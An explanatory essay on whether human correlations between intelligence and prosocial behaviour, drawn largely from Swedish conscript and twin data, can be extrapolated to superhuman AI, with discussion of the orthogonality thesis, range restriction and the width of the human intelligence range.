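# Range Restriction: Extending Human Intelligence–Morality Correlations to Superhuman Minds

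## The inference from human data and the disputed step

People who score higher on intelligence tests behave slightly better, on average, by ordinary moral standards. They tend to give a little more to charity, vote more often and collect fewer criminal convictions. Some people who think about advanced AI have asked whether this pattern says anything about a superintelligence, meaning a mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks. If cleverer people are on the whole better people, perhaps a mind much cleverer than any person would be better still. The argument runs in this order:

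1. Among people, those with higher scores behave better on average.
2. The trend continues past the top of the human range.
3. So a superintelligence would probably behave well.

Researchers can test whether intelligence correlates with morality in humans by collecting more human data. Most of the dispute is about whether the correlation extends to superhuman minds. Nobody has tested this, because the studies behind the claim included only humans, who may span only a narrow band of possible intelligence.

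### Scores, slopes and ranges

An IQ score places a person relative to other people. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread, at 15 points, so an IQ of 115 is one SD above average and an IQ of 145 is three. Here, "the human range" means the span from three SDs below average to three above, which includes almost everybody.

Two numbers describe how conduct changes with IQ, the correlation and the slope. The correlation, *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities move together in a given sample. At 0 the best-fitting straight line through the data is flat, and at 1 every point lies on a rising line. The slope is the average change in conduct for each added SD of intelligence. If conduct is also measured in SDs, the slope of the best-fitting line equals the correlation.

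Suppose, for illustration, that IQ and some overall measure of good conduct correlate at 0.2, that the relationship is linear, and that people's conduct is normally distributed around the line. The predicted conduct of a person *x* SDs above average in IQ is then 0.2 × *x*, and individuals scatter around that prediction with an SD of √(1 − 0.2²), or about 0.98. For a person with an IQ of 145, the line gives 0.6 SDs above average, and about 27% of people at that level would still behave worse than the average person. For a machine at 20 SDs, a figure chosen only because it is far outside the human range, the same line gives 4 SDs above average, and the chance of worse-than-average conduct drops to about 1 in 45,000.

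Those two predictions rest on the same data. Within the human range, the data support a mild statistical tendency with many exceptions. The near-certainty about the machine comes entirely from extrapolation, which is using a fitted relationship to predict outside the range where it was measured.

Range restriction is the related problem of measuring a relationship in a sample that covers only part of a variable's possible values. A study of students at a selective university has a restricted range, since the university has turned away most low scorers. Statisticians usually worry about samples narrower than the human population, but when the question is about superintelligence, the whole human population is the narrow sample.

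### What the orthogonality thesis claims

The standard objection to expecting good conduct from intelligence alone is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described intelligence and final goals (things an agent wants for their own sake) as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". On this view, nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal, so a brilliant mind could care only about counting the grains of sand on one beach.

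His argument depends on defining intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from means to ends. A search for good plans can serve any goal and doesn't determine which goal an agent has. He allows some exceptions. A system with very little intelligence may lack the memory to hold complicated motives, and an intelligent system with a strong desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also considers the objection that there might be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them. He replies that an agent could still plan superbly while lacking whatever other faculty is needed to grasp those facts.

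People use the name of the thesis for claims of quite different strength, and human data bear on each of them differently.

In a footnote, Bostrom says the thesis implies that most combinations of goal and intelligence are logically possible, but not that any particular combination is easy to build. A correlation among people cannot refute this, because a clever and unkind mind might still be possible even if every clever person who ever lived had been kind. Human cases can lend the claim a little support, since one brilliant and cruel person shows that the pairing can occur at that level of ability.

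A second claim, often made in discussion, is that intelligence and good values are imperfectly correlated. This is true of humans, since no study of conduct and test scores finds a correlation near 1. Critics consider the claim too weak to be interesting. Its defenders answer that they keep meeting people who assume a sufficiently clever machine would realise that killing is wrong, and that these people need to hear it.

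The claim that matters for safety is that the correlation between intelligence and morality is too weak to rely on. This claim is about how the minds people are likely to build are likely to behave, so evidence from humans could bear on it. If clever people behaved no better than others, the hopeful argument that superhuman minds would behave well would lose its starting point. But a finding that clever people do behave better supports that argument only if there is also reason to think the correlation holds outside the human range.

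Writers shift between these claims in ways that can favour either side. The Effective Altruism Forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects to the conclusion, drawn from the thesis, that designers cannot rely on an agent being moral just because it is superintelligent. The post points out that people rely to differing degrees on many things that are not perfectly certain, such as the sunrise and their neighbours' habits. Read naturally, the conclusion means that the danger is large enough to worry about in practice, but the argument for it shows only that an AI with strange motives is conceivable. The post also allows that the motives of superintelligent systems could turn out to be strongly correlated with one another, as human motives are, without any law that forces them to converge.

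That criticism is fair, because showing that something is possible does not show that it is likely. A defender of the thesis who wants to say "too weak to rely on" needs a further argument. The psychology paper by Myers and Everett, *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, makes a smaller version of the same mistake. It correctly says that the thesis does not claim statistical independence and is compatible with a positive correlation in practice. A few paragraphs later, it says that knowing how intelligent an AI is should give no diagnostic information about its goals, which would follow from independence but not from possibility.

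However, the difference between what is possible and what is likely only leaves the question open, which is not enough to save the hopeful argument. The human trend is one possible basis for an answer.

### The argument over extending the trend

People who follow AI safety have argued about this candidate online, usually a few paragraphs at a time. One complaint is that the field has not engaged with research linking higher IQ with less antisocial behaviour and less violence. Most people would call these moral differences, so the research appears to count against the stronger forms of the thesis. The critics accept that there are good philosophical grounds for the thesis as applied to machines, but they want a positive explanation of why intelligence and good conduct should not go together in machines when they seem to in people.

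The bluntest reply is that the literature isn't worth engaging with. On this view, anyone who believes that the correlation extends to machine superintelligence, and from avoiding crime to human values in general, should write the argument down and defend it, and would find the holes while doing so. The reply includes a comparison to rockets, whose safety record improves with size, though nobody should trust that trend indefinitely. There is a real weakness here that is unrelated to range. A criminal record measures only a small part of morality, so a superintelligence that never broke a law could still do enormous harm.

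This is too quick an answer to the request for an explanation, though, and better ones exist. One is that humans occupy a small region of the space of possible minds. Bostrom remarks that the personalities of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to us only because our sense of scale comes from other humans, and that in the space of all possible minds the two are close neighbours with nearly identical brains. On this view, a correlation among people reflects how humans happen to be distributed within their small region and carries little information about minds outside it.

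Another answer concerns why clever people might be nicer. Most people already care about somebody. When they behave badly, it is often because a mistaken belief makes it look sensible or because they lack self-control, and both failings may be less common among clever people. Much of what divides people's values, such as blind faith or tribal loyalty, may also come from people failing to think through their own desires, so cleverer people would end up with more similar values.

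This explanation is a decent reason to expect the human trend, but it also shows where the trend might stop. In each version, intelligence removes obstacles between people and the concerns they already have from evolution and upbringing. A mind that began with no concern for anyone would have no such concerns for extra intelligence to bring out, and clearer thinking would make it better at pursuing whatever it did want. Anyone who expects the trend to extend to a superintelligence therefore has to explain where its starting concerns would come from. The human data provide no evidence on that, because everyone in the data started with roughly the same concerns.

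The same caution applies to findings that show no positive correlation. A commenter on the forum post *If moral realism is true then the orthogonality thesis is…* looked up how test performance correlated with statements about doing good in PersonalityMap, a database of survey answers probably drawn mostly from the United States, and found no meaningful positive link. The commenter took this as local evidence for the thesis but added that it could not simply be extrapolated to AI. The measure was also weak, because people rated their own goodness and those with lower test scores may overrate themselves. Even with a perfect measure, the lack of a correlation among humans would be no better a guide to minds far outside the human range than a positive correlation would be.

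### How readily people make the inference

People readily infer morality from intelligence, whether or not the inference is sound. Myers and Everett ran nine studies of this inference, publicly registering their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. They report a total of 3,895 participants, all British adults recruited online, though the sample sizes listed for the individual studies add up to 3,913. Participants read descriptions of an AI or, in the later studies, of either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom, and then rated that character.

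In one design, each participant read about a single character whom experts had supposedly tested and found to have either extremely high or very low intelligence. Participants rated the highly intelligent characters as more moral, and the intelligence description accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings not explained by the other factors in the analysis. In another design, participants first rated a character of very low intelligence and then read that a breakthrough had drastically raised the character's intelligence. One character, Tom, took a pill that gave him superhuman intelligence. His morality rating rose by only 0.22 points on a seven-point scale, while the AI character's rating rose by 0.89 points more than his.

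One objection is that "intelligence" sounds like praise and "morality" includes much knowledge. Myers and Everett tested for this by telling participants to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve one's goals, which is close to Bostrom's definition, and by splitting morality into competence and motivation. Moral competence covered understanding norms, predicting good and bad outcomes and explaining judgments, while moral motivation covered wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair.

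Competence rose by about 2.4 points when the character became more intelligent. Motivation also rose, but less, by 0.84 points for Tom and by a further 0.91 for the AI. When a final study asked directly what the breakthrough would change, participants said it would make both characters more motivated to act morally, to about the same degree.

Participants' expectations about danger were less consistent. Extra intelligence made the AI seem very slightly less dangerous in one study but more dangerous in the final study, even though participants there also expected to trust it more.

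These results come from short invented stories and measure what people expect of machines, so they are not evidence of how machines behave. They do show that people will extend the inference well outside the human range without being asked to justify it, since the breakthrough stories go from very low to superhuman intelligence within a paragraph. It is less clear that people are extending a pattern they have noticed in other people. If they were, one would expect the inference to be at least as strong for Tom, but in two of the studies it was markedly stronger for the AI. Myers and Everett suggest that people regard morality as natural in humans but as something a machine would have to reason its way to. If that is right, the popular belief rests on an idea about machines and may have little to do with human correlations.

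### What the inference needs

An argument that does start from the human correlations needs four things:

- **A measured trend.** Higher intelligence has to go with better conduct in real samples, with outcomes that capture more of morality than staying out of court.
- **A scale that reaches beyond people.** IQ ranks people against one another, so "20 SDs above average" has to mean something for a mind that no test has ever ranked.
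- **A functional form.** This is the assumed shape of the curve that links intelligence to conduct. A straight line gave the comforting figure of 1 in 45,000, and a curve that levels off after the human range would not.
- **Conditions that stay the same.** Whatever produces the trend in people has to be at work in the new mind as well. Bostrom considers one case where it might be, a digital copy of a human brain that inherits its template's motives and later grows more intelligent, and even there he warns that copying or enhancement could corrupt them. Myers and Everett describe a less reassuring case in present AI systems, where more capable models do tend to match human moral intuitions better. They attribute this largely to deliberate safety training, and say that a capable model without the training does not show the same alignment.

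## What studies of people find across the range of test scores

Nearly every young man in Sweden took an intelligence test when he enlisted for military service between 1969 and 1997. *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior* (Elinder and Erixson, 2025) links those scores to government records of prosocial behaviour (conduct that benefits others) decades later for 1.2 million people. Elinder and Erixson describe it as the first large study to use objective measures of both intelligence and prosocial behaviour. The final version appeared in the *Economic Journal*, and an earlier working paper with the same title has slightly different figures and much useful detail.

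### The Swedish conscripts

Almost all the subjects were men born between 1951 and 1979, who took the test at 18 or 19. More than 90% of each year's men took part, and the army excused only those with severe disabilities, so the sample comes close to the whole male population. The test covered logic, verbal ability, spatial ability and technical comprehension. Recruits had a reason to try hard, because higher scores led to more attractive postings. The army sorted the results into nine bands. The lowest covers IQs below 76, the middle one 96 to 104, and the top one those above 126.

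Elinder and Erixson looked at three kinds of conduct, each recorded as a yes or a no:

- **Giving.** Did the man make at least one gift of 200 kronor (about $20) or more to an approved charity between 2012 and 2015? The charities reported gifts to the tax agency themselves, so clever men gained no advantage from being good at tax forms.
- **Voting.** Did he vote in the 2009 European Parliament election, in which 45.5% of the electorate took part? These records cover the 856,795 men born in 1960 or later.
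- **Eco-friendly cars.** Did anyone in his household own a car that ran on ethanol, natural gas, biodiesel or electricity between 2007 and 2015?

All three behaviors became more common at every step from the lowest band to the highest. Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* gives the published gains per SD of intelligence as 40% for giving, 31% for voting and 14% for cars. The working paper has 41%, 30% and 14%. Only the table's column of published gains comes from the final version.

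| Behaviour (men) | Published gain per SD | Gain per SD in percentage points | Top band compared with middle band | Top band compared with bottom band | Gain per SD within twin pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving to charity | 40% | 7.1 | more than twice as likely | more than 5 times as likely | 26% |
| Voting | 31% | 12.8 | 70% more likely | more than 3 times as likely | 11% |
| Eco-friendly car | 14% | 1.7 | 30% more likely | almost twice as likely | 13% |

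The 40% gain is relative to a small base. About 17% of the men gave to charity, and each SD of intelligence added about 7 percentage points. Dividing each slope by the SD of its yes-or-no outcome gives a correlation that can be compared with other studies. For giving, that SD is √(0.17 × 0.83), or about 0.38, and 0.071 divided by 0.38 gives a correlation of about 0.19. The same calculation gives about 0.26 for voting and 0.05 for owning an eco-friendly car. So test scores account for 3 or 4% of the variation in giving, about 7% of the variation in voting, and almost none of the variation in eco-friendly car ownership.

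The three outcomes also cover only a small part of morality. Elinder and Erixson say that giving, voting and buying a cleaner car merely contain prosocial elements, and that less intelligent people may be just as helpful in ways the registers don't record, such as volunteering. For example, the measure of giving includes a single $20 donation in four years but not every weekend spent looking after a neighbour.

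The results for women were similar but less certain, because women enlisted voluntarily and only about 3,200 took the test. Giving rose by 22% per SD and voting by 16%. The increase for cars was small enough to be due to chance.

### The shape of the Swedish trend

The bands give a rough idea of the shape of each trend, and none appears to level off. If the rate of giving in the middle band is set at 1, the top band is a little above 2 and the bottom band is around 0.4, so giving rises by about 0.6 over the lower half of the range and by more than 1 over the upper half. Voting follows the same pattern more weakly, and car ownership rises by about the same amount in both halves.

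The apparent acceleration in giving depends partly on the units. Statisticians often measure yes-or-no outcomes in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If about 16% of the middle band gave, the odds of giving rose by a factor of between 2.5 and 3 in each half of the range, so the trend looks steady. Both descriptions fit every band in the data, but they would lead to different predictions for scores far above those bands.

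The study provides very little information about the highest scorers. Its top band combines everyone above about +1.75 SDs into a single average. If the scores follow a normal curve, the band holds about 4% of the men, or some 50,000 people, with an average IQ of about 132. Most of them would be near the bottom of the band, and only about 1,700 would have an IQ above 145. If giving stopped rising at an IQ of 130, the band's average for giving would be only a point or two lower than if giving had kept rising. The nine bands show a rising trend up to about +1.75 SDs but not its shape beyond that point.

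### How much of the trend comes from intelligence

Clever people tend to have clever parents, better-off families and safer neighbourhoods, and any of these might make a person more likely to give to charity or vote. A machine would have none of them, so the correlation found in people may not extend to it.

To deal with this, Elinder and Erixson compared twin brothers (5,890 pairs in the working paper) to see whether the one with the higher test score was also more likely to give, vote or own a cleaner car. Anything the brothers shared, such as parents, school and neighbourhood, cancels out. In about 70% of the pairs, the brothers' scores differed by at least one band. Elinder and Erixson also held constant the army's rating of each man's personality, which covered emotional stability, persistence and willingness to take responsibility.

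The trends were weaker between brothers but still present. The trend for giving fell from 41% per SD to 26%, for voting from 30% to 11%, and for cars only from 14% to 13%. Errors in test scores, such as when a brother has a bad day at the test, make the trend look weaker than it is, and more so within pairs than across the population. Elinder and Erixson corrected for this with published estimates of the test's reliability and got nearly identical results.

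The published version differs a little here. Petrova (2026), in *Intelligence found to predict prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving*, reports 5,786 pairs and says that the twin result for cars was not statistically significant. In the working paper it was barely significant, with a p-value of 0.036 against the usual cutoff of 0.05. Uppsala University's announcement still says that clear connections remained for environmentally conscious choices, which seems too strong. Both versions attribute roughly half of the overall association to background.

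Even in the twin comparison, genes that affect both test scores and generosity could produce part of the remaining trend. Elinder and Erixson identified twins as brothers with the same parents and the same quarter of birth, which mixes identical twins with fraternal ones, who share only about half of the genes that vary between people. The title of Yoon-Mi Hur's 2020 study of Nigerian twins goes further, stating that shared genetic influences entirely explain the relationship between cognitive abilities and prosocial behaviour. Elinder and Erixson accept that nobody has found a feasible way to estimate an unbiased causal effect of intelligence on anything.

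Halving the trend changes predictions about people only modestly but greatly changes extrapolations to machines. In the earlier illustration, a correlation of 0.2 gave a machine 20 SDs above the human mean a 1 in 45,000 chance of behaving worse than the average person. With a correlation of 0.1 and all else equal, the chance is about 1 in 45. Relying on the straight line would therefore require knowing its slope more precisely than human studies have measured it.

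Elinder and Erixson tested whether more intelligent men gave more because they were richer, more educated, married or had children. Income did not explain the link. Education explained very little in the working paper and somewhat more in the published version. Elinder (2019), in *Altruism, bequests and charitable giving*, a report on the wider research project, also studied Sweden's primary school reform of the 1950s and 1960s, which lengthened schooling and put more emphasis on good citizenship. The reform did not make pupils more generous, more tolerant or more likely to vote in later life.

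A vaccination study by the same team offers a better clue. Elinder, Erixson and Öhman (2023), in *Cognitive ability, health policy, and the dynamics of COVID-19 vaccination*, found that among more than 700,000 Swedes, people with higher scores got vaccinated sooner, even in comparisons between twins. But when the authorities booked people's appointments for them, the difference almost completely disappeared, according to Elinder's project report. Vaccination also protects the person vaccinated, so it isn't a pure measure of goodwill. Still, because the gap nearly closed when someone else did the booking, it probably has more to do with handling a complicated decision than with caring about others. That supports the explanation that intelligence helps people act on concerns they already have.

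### Self-reports, games and personality

Behavior recorded in public registers might not reflect what people want, so Elinder and Erixson also used a survey in which 581 of the enlisted men rated their own altruism from 0 to 10. In the working paper, men who scored one SD higher in intelligence rated themselves 0.15 SDs more altruistic on average, so intelligence accounted for about 2% of the variation in the ratings. The survey's terms barred the researchers from linking the answers to the registers, so they couldn't check whether the men who called themselves altruistic gave more to charity.

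A large international survey by Falk and colleagues (2018) found a weaker link of 0.04. It used people's ratings of their own maths skills instead of an intelligence test, and those ratings correlate at only 0.40 with the Swedish test. Elinder and Erixson got 0.11 when they used the same maths question on their own sample, so the poorer measure of intelligence explains some, but not most, of the difference between 0.15 and 0.04.

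Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Is IQ related to charitable behavior?*, found no clear link between IQ and giving or volunteering. They asked 662 people how much money they had given to charity in the past year and how many hours they had volunteered in the past three months. The correlation with IQ was 0.01 for money and −0.06 for hours, and adjusting for income made no difference. They say this contradicts most of the literature. With a sample of this size, the usual margin of error on a correlation is about 0.08 either way, so their result is compatible with a very small positive link but not with the 0.19 that the Swedish figures imply.

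The two studies also measured different things. The Swedish registers record whether a man gave at all, while the survey asked people to recall how much they gave. Giving some money and giving a lot may have different causes. The volunteering result is the only figure here for gifts of time, and it points slightly against the idea that more intelligent people are kinder. But it comes from one small survey, so it is weak evidence either way.

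Laboratory games give the most mixed results. In the dictator game, a player decides how to split a sum of money with a stranger, who has no say. In a public goods game, each player decides how much money to put into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally among the players. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by holding back. Elinder and Erixson list four studies in which more intelligent people were less generous or cooperative, three in which they were more so, and two that found no link.

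Even that count overstates the positive evidence, because one of the three positive studies, *Why are smarter individuals more prosocial?*, used questionnaires rather than a game. Among its 518 undergraduates, those who scored higher on a reasoning test reported more helpful behaviour, and differences in empathy and in how much they valued being moral accounted for the link.

Games with strangers may remove the practical reasons for being nice. A player who will never meet the other person again loses nothing by keeping the money, and a clever player is more likely to notice this. One of the four negative studies found that intelligent people betrayed their partner more often in a prisoner's dilemma played once, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other although both would do better if they cooperated. In repeated versions of the game, experimenters have found that more intelligent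 players cooperate more, but only when another round is likely. This is what one would expect if clever people behave well partly because they see that it benefits them. Elinder and Erixson also mention this possibility and cannot rule it out with their register data, although an anonymous vote in a European election is hard to explain as a strategy.

Personality seems to be mostly separate from intelligence. Elinder and Erixson cite a textbook finding that the five broad traits psychologists use to describe personality, including agreeableness, have little or no correlation with intelligence. If kindness were a matter of temperament, we would therefore expect it to correlate only weakly with test scores. The army's personality rating did correlate with intelligence, at 0.38, but among twins it had no connection with giving, voting or car ownership once the researchers accounted for test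 scores.

### Crime and antisocial traits

Psychopathy is a cluster of traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse and manipulativeness. Hervey Cleckley's 1941 account listed "good intelligence" as one of its marks, which fits the popular picture of the evil genius. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems* (Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell, 2018) tested this link by combining 105 correlations from earlier studies, covering 27,094 participants. Psychopathy correlated with intelligence at −0.07, so people with more psychopathic traits were on average very slightly less intelligent.

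Two related diagnoses had slightly stronger negative correlations with intelligence. The correlation was −0.13 for antisocial personality disorder, which psychiatrists diagnose largely from a history of harmful behaviour, and −0.11 for conduct disorder, its counterpart in children. Oppositional defiant disorder, which involves persistent defiance and hostility towards adults, had a positive correlation of 0.06, but this figure came from only three studies. The correlation of −0.07 for psychopathy explains half of one per cent of its variation, so knowing that someone is very clever barely helps to predict whether they are callous.

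Low scores are more firmly linked to crime itself. Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues excluded studies that counted only convictions or reported offences, but they briefly summarise that literature. People with lower intelligence are more likely to offend, have longer criminal careers and are more often violent in prison. They also cite a meta-analysis by Ttofi and colleagues (2016) that found higher intelligence protected against offending. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) also used the Swedish army's scores to study whether family background explains the link between intelligence and crime.

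These findings show the direction of the trend but not its shape, because a single correlation or odds ratio can be the same whether offending falls steadily across the whole range or falls steeply at low scores and hardly at all above the average. The shape matters for extrapolating to superhuman minds. Most people are never convicted of a serious crime, so conviction rates have little room to fall among high scorers. Convictions also depend on being caught. If more intelligent offenders are better at avoiding the police, the trend in convictions would overstate the trend in crime, probably by more at higher levels of intelligence. Conviction data therefore could not show whether a superintelligence with no convictions was honest or just good at avoiding detection.

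### Tests for a bend

The best tests of how outcomes change across the range of intelligence come from outside morality. *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) tested the common belief that intelligence stops helping, or starts to hurt, beyond an IQ of about 100 or 120. It used four long-running studies of representative groups in the United States and Britain, with a total of 48,558 people. Each study measured ability in youth and then followed people's education, work, health and social lives.

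Brown and colleagues compared how well a straight line and a curve fitted each outcome, using R², the share of the variation in an outcome that the fitted line or curve explains. The average R² for straight lines ranged from 0.002 to 0.256, depending on the outcome. Allowing a curve raised R² by 0.001 on average. The few larger curves mostly did not recur in the other groups or in later surveys of the same people. Brown and colleagues found no threshold above which higher ability stopped being an advantage, and virtually no outcome for which it was a drawback.

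Research on work and money supports the same conclusion. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* describes five shapes that the relationship between childhood ability and adult financial well-being might take, and notes that most earlier work assumed a straight line. That assumption is based partly on a meta-analysis of job performance, in which only 5 to 6% of the studies found anything other than a straight line.

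This is good evidence against a sharp turn in the middle of the human range, since tens of thousands of people show no sign that the benefits of intelligence run out at an IQ of 120. It is much weaker evidence about the top end, because only about 2% of people score above 130. If an outcome rose by 0.3 SDs for each SD of intelligence and then went flat above 130, a curve with exactly the right bend would add only about 0.0005 to the R² of a straight line. That is half the average gain that Brown and colleagues treated as practically insignificant.

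Another limitation is that income, schooling, body mass index, depression and sociability mostly measure how well a person's own life is going. People can use extra ability to improve these outcomes for themselves whatever else they care about, so we would expect steady improvement with test scores in a selfish population as much as in a generous one. The hopeful argument about superintelligence depends on steady improvement in how people treat others. The Swedish bands come closest to testing for that, but they don't distinguish among people who score above 126.

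### People with very high scores

Studies of gifted people might fill the gap, since they begin at the scores where the Swedish bands end. The systematic review *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents* finds, in its section on achievement, that high IQ goes with better school results, more years of education, higher status, higher income and longer life. These are again benefits to the gifted people themselves.

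There is a little evidence about public-spirited conduct among people well above average in ability. Elinder and Erixson cite a 2005 study by Sunshine Hillygus of American college graduates, in which those with higher scores on the SAT, a university entrance test, were more politically engaged. So the trend for civic behaviour seems to continue past the level of ability needed to finish a degree. But the study used survey answers, and political engagement can serve a person's own interests as easily as other people's.

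Stuart Armstrong, who has defended the orthogonality thesis, observes informally that scientists, a group near the top of the range, vary widely in their morality. We would expect this even if more intelligent people were slightly more moral on average. Suppose a group of scientists all have IQs of 130, and the correlation of 0.15 from the altruism survey holds for moral conduct in general. Their average morality would be 0.3 SDs above the population's, and about 38% of them would still be less moral than the average person.

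## How narrow the human range is, and on what scale

The Swedish data put everyone with an IQ above 126 into a single band. A better test could separate those people, but many critics of the hopeful argument would not expect that to help much. In their view, all humans, including the cleverest, occupy a small part of the possible range of intelligence, so a superintelligence would be far beyond any data we could collect. That may be right, but how far apart minds are depends on the unit of measurement, and the two sides use different units.

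### Brain design and performance

Bostrom's evidence that human minds are very similar is anatomical. All human brains have the same layered cortex, built from the same types of neuron. However, he concedes in a footnote that apparently small differences can have profound effects on function. This concession is important because an argument about superintelligence depends on what minds can do, not on their anatomy.

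Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, made a similar claim with a diagram in *My Childhood Role Model* (2008). He says that in everyday life the scale of intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. He draws a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left end and the last two almost touching. Distance on the line represents difference in brain design. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and perhaps some minor genetic differences, while a chimpanzee's brain differs far more from both. When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram in 2006, he said Einstein should be way off to the right. Yudkowsky fills that part of the line with minds from science fiction, and admits that generalising from fiction is a fallacy.

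AI Impacts, a research project on how AI might develop, disagrees in *The range of human intelligence*, arguing that similar designs can perform very differently. Runners have nearly identical bodies, but the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. Mutations are also a reason to expect large differences in ability within one brain design. Each generation acquires new harmful ones, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people carry different loads of them. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it work much worse, even if building a better machine would be very hard.

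Even if we accept brain measurements as a stand-in for intelligence, they don't settle which scale to use. Scott Alexander's blog post *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* considers the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with what its body size would predict. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 units against 2). Alexander didn't know which comparison to use.

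Most of this argument also concerns minds less intelligent than ours. Whether a village idiot is closer in intelligence to Einstein or to a chimpanzee has little bearing on how far minds can surpass Einstein, a question AI Impacts says its article doesn't address.

### How long AI took to cross the human range

The history of AI gives a more direct test. If the human range is narrow, a program that plays as well as a poor human player should soon beat the best, but this didn't happen in chess.

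In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings predicts the share of points the stronger one will score, which is about 91% for a gap of 400. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) puts human ratings between about 800 for a beginner and a record of 2,882. A program played at about 800 in 1957, though AI Impacts could not trace the source of that estimate, and no program was rated above the best human until 2006. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that even the strongest Go programs took more than 30 years to cross the human range. In the strategy game StarCraft, it took about 21 years (Korzekwa, 2020). In image classification, programs took only 3 years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs (AI Impacts, 2020).

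Researchers have since made similar comparisons for language models. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* places human test-takers on the same scale as AI models, using published scores on technical and scientific benchmarks. It estimates that the best models passed the average person in December 2022 and PhD-level specialists in May 2025.

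| Task | Part of the human range | Time to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to best player | about 49 years |
| Checkers | Respectable amateur to near the top | about 40 years |
| Go | Beginner to best player | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to best player | about 21 years |
| ImageNet photographs | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |
| Technical and scientific benchmarks | Average person to PhD specialist | about 2.5 years |

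The time AI took to cross the human range depends on how fast the programs were improving as well as on how wide the range is. So the slow crossings in board games and the fast ones elsewhere don't by themselves show that the human range is wider in board games. The chess crossing began on the computers of the 1950s, while the language models had far more computing power and money behind them. The same range that took 49 years to cross at the old rate of improvement might take two or three at the new one.

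The table also measures skill, not intelligence. A brilliant physicist who has just learned chess is still a beginner, and the gap between beginner and champion includes years of practice, whereas the Swedish conscripts differed in general ability. AI Impacts acknowledges that learning may explain much of the spread. The same problem affects a comparison in the forum thread *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum*. On a learning task from a 1960s psychology paper, where lower scores meant faster learning, chimpanzees scored 1,310, children aged four to six scored 760 and the best humans scored 138. The gap between the children and the best humans is slightly wider than the gap between the children and the chimpanzees, but the children were slower partly because of their age.

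How machines compare with people also varies widely by task. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a follow-up from the same lab at the end of August 2026, replaced the lab's single scale with four. On science questions, the best models had for some time been above every group of humans, including committees of experts. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts. The lab warns that it had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, and that four of its ten runs placed the human groups somewhat differently. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes the same unevenness, with machines crossing the human range quickly on well-specified tasks and humans keeping lasting advantages in, for example, genuinely novel problems. At the other extreme, robots succeed at only 12%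 of household tasks, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so machines have spent decades below the human range there.

Only a few of these cases provide evidence about the range above human ability. In chess, the best program of July 2020 had a rating of 3,558, which is 676 points above the best human ever, and should take about 98% of the points in a match between them. Human players still cover about three quarters of the distance from a beginner to that program, though nobody knows how much higher chess ratings could go. Checkers has a known ceiling, because researchers solved the game in 2007 and no program can improve on perfect play. Human players cover a large part of the range below that ceiling.

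I think the claim that humans span a narrow range holds for brain design but not for chess. For general intelligence, we can't assess it until someone specifies a unit, and IQ is the obvious candidate.

### Why an IQ of 1,000 has no meaning

An IQ score is a rank. Test makers give the test to a large reference sample, work out what share of the sample a person outscored, and find the point on a bell curve that has the same share below it. Someone who outscores 84% of people gets 115, and someone who outscores 99.87% gets 145.

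The bell shape of IQ scores comes from the test makers. In the discussion of *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?* (2025), tickybob took the near-perfect bell curve of test results as evidence about how ability is distributed. A commenter replied that publishers deliberately convert the raw results to get a fixed average and spread. A person at 130 outscores more people than a person at 115, but we don't know that the step from 115 to 130 is the same amount of extra intelligence as the step from 100 to 115.

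It also means that the scale has an upper limit. The rarest rank a living person can hold is first among about 8 billion, which corresponds to an IQ of about 195. The machine 20 SDs above average in the opening illustration would have an IQ of 400, a score that about one in 10⁸⁸ people would reach. For an IQ of 1,000, it would be about one in 10⁷⁸⁴. No population is large enough for anyone to hold these ranks, so we can't infer from the scores what the machine could do. If it answered every question on an actual IQ test correctly, it would get the maximum score, as a very clever person might.

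People still cite IQs far beyond the human range. Alexander reports a calculation by the physicist Stephen Hsu that genetic engineering could in principle produce people a hundred SDs above average. Alexander puts this at an IQ of about 1,000, though at 15 points per SD it would be 1,600. The figure could be meaningful if it measured something other than rank, such as how many favourable gene variants a person carries, but we still wouldn't know what those variants do in combinations nobody has ever had. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) imagines an AI with an IQ of 6,455 and points out that the AI might just be a set of special-purpose algorithms for answering test questions.

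That possibility is more realistic now that language models score above the human average on IQ tests. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) say that scores on these tests may correlate with a wider set of abilities in humans, but that the same need not hold for another kind of mind. They also doubt that any single number could capture general intelligence, because there are many equally reasonable ways to weight the different abilities.

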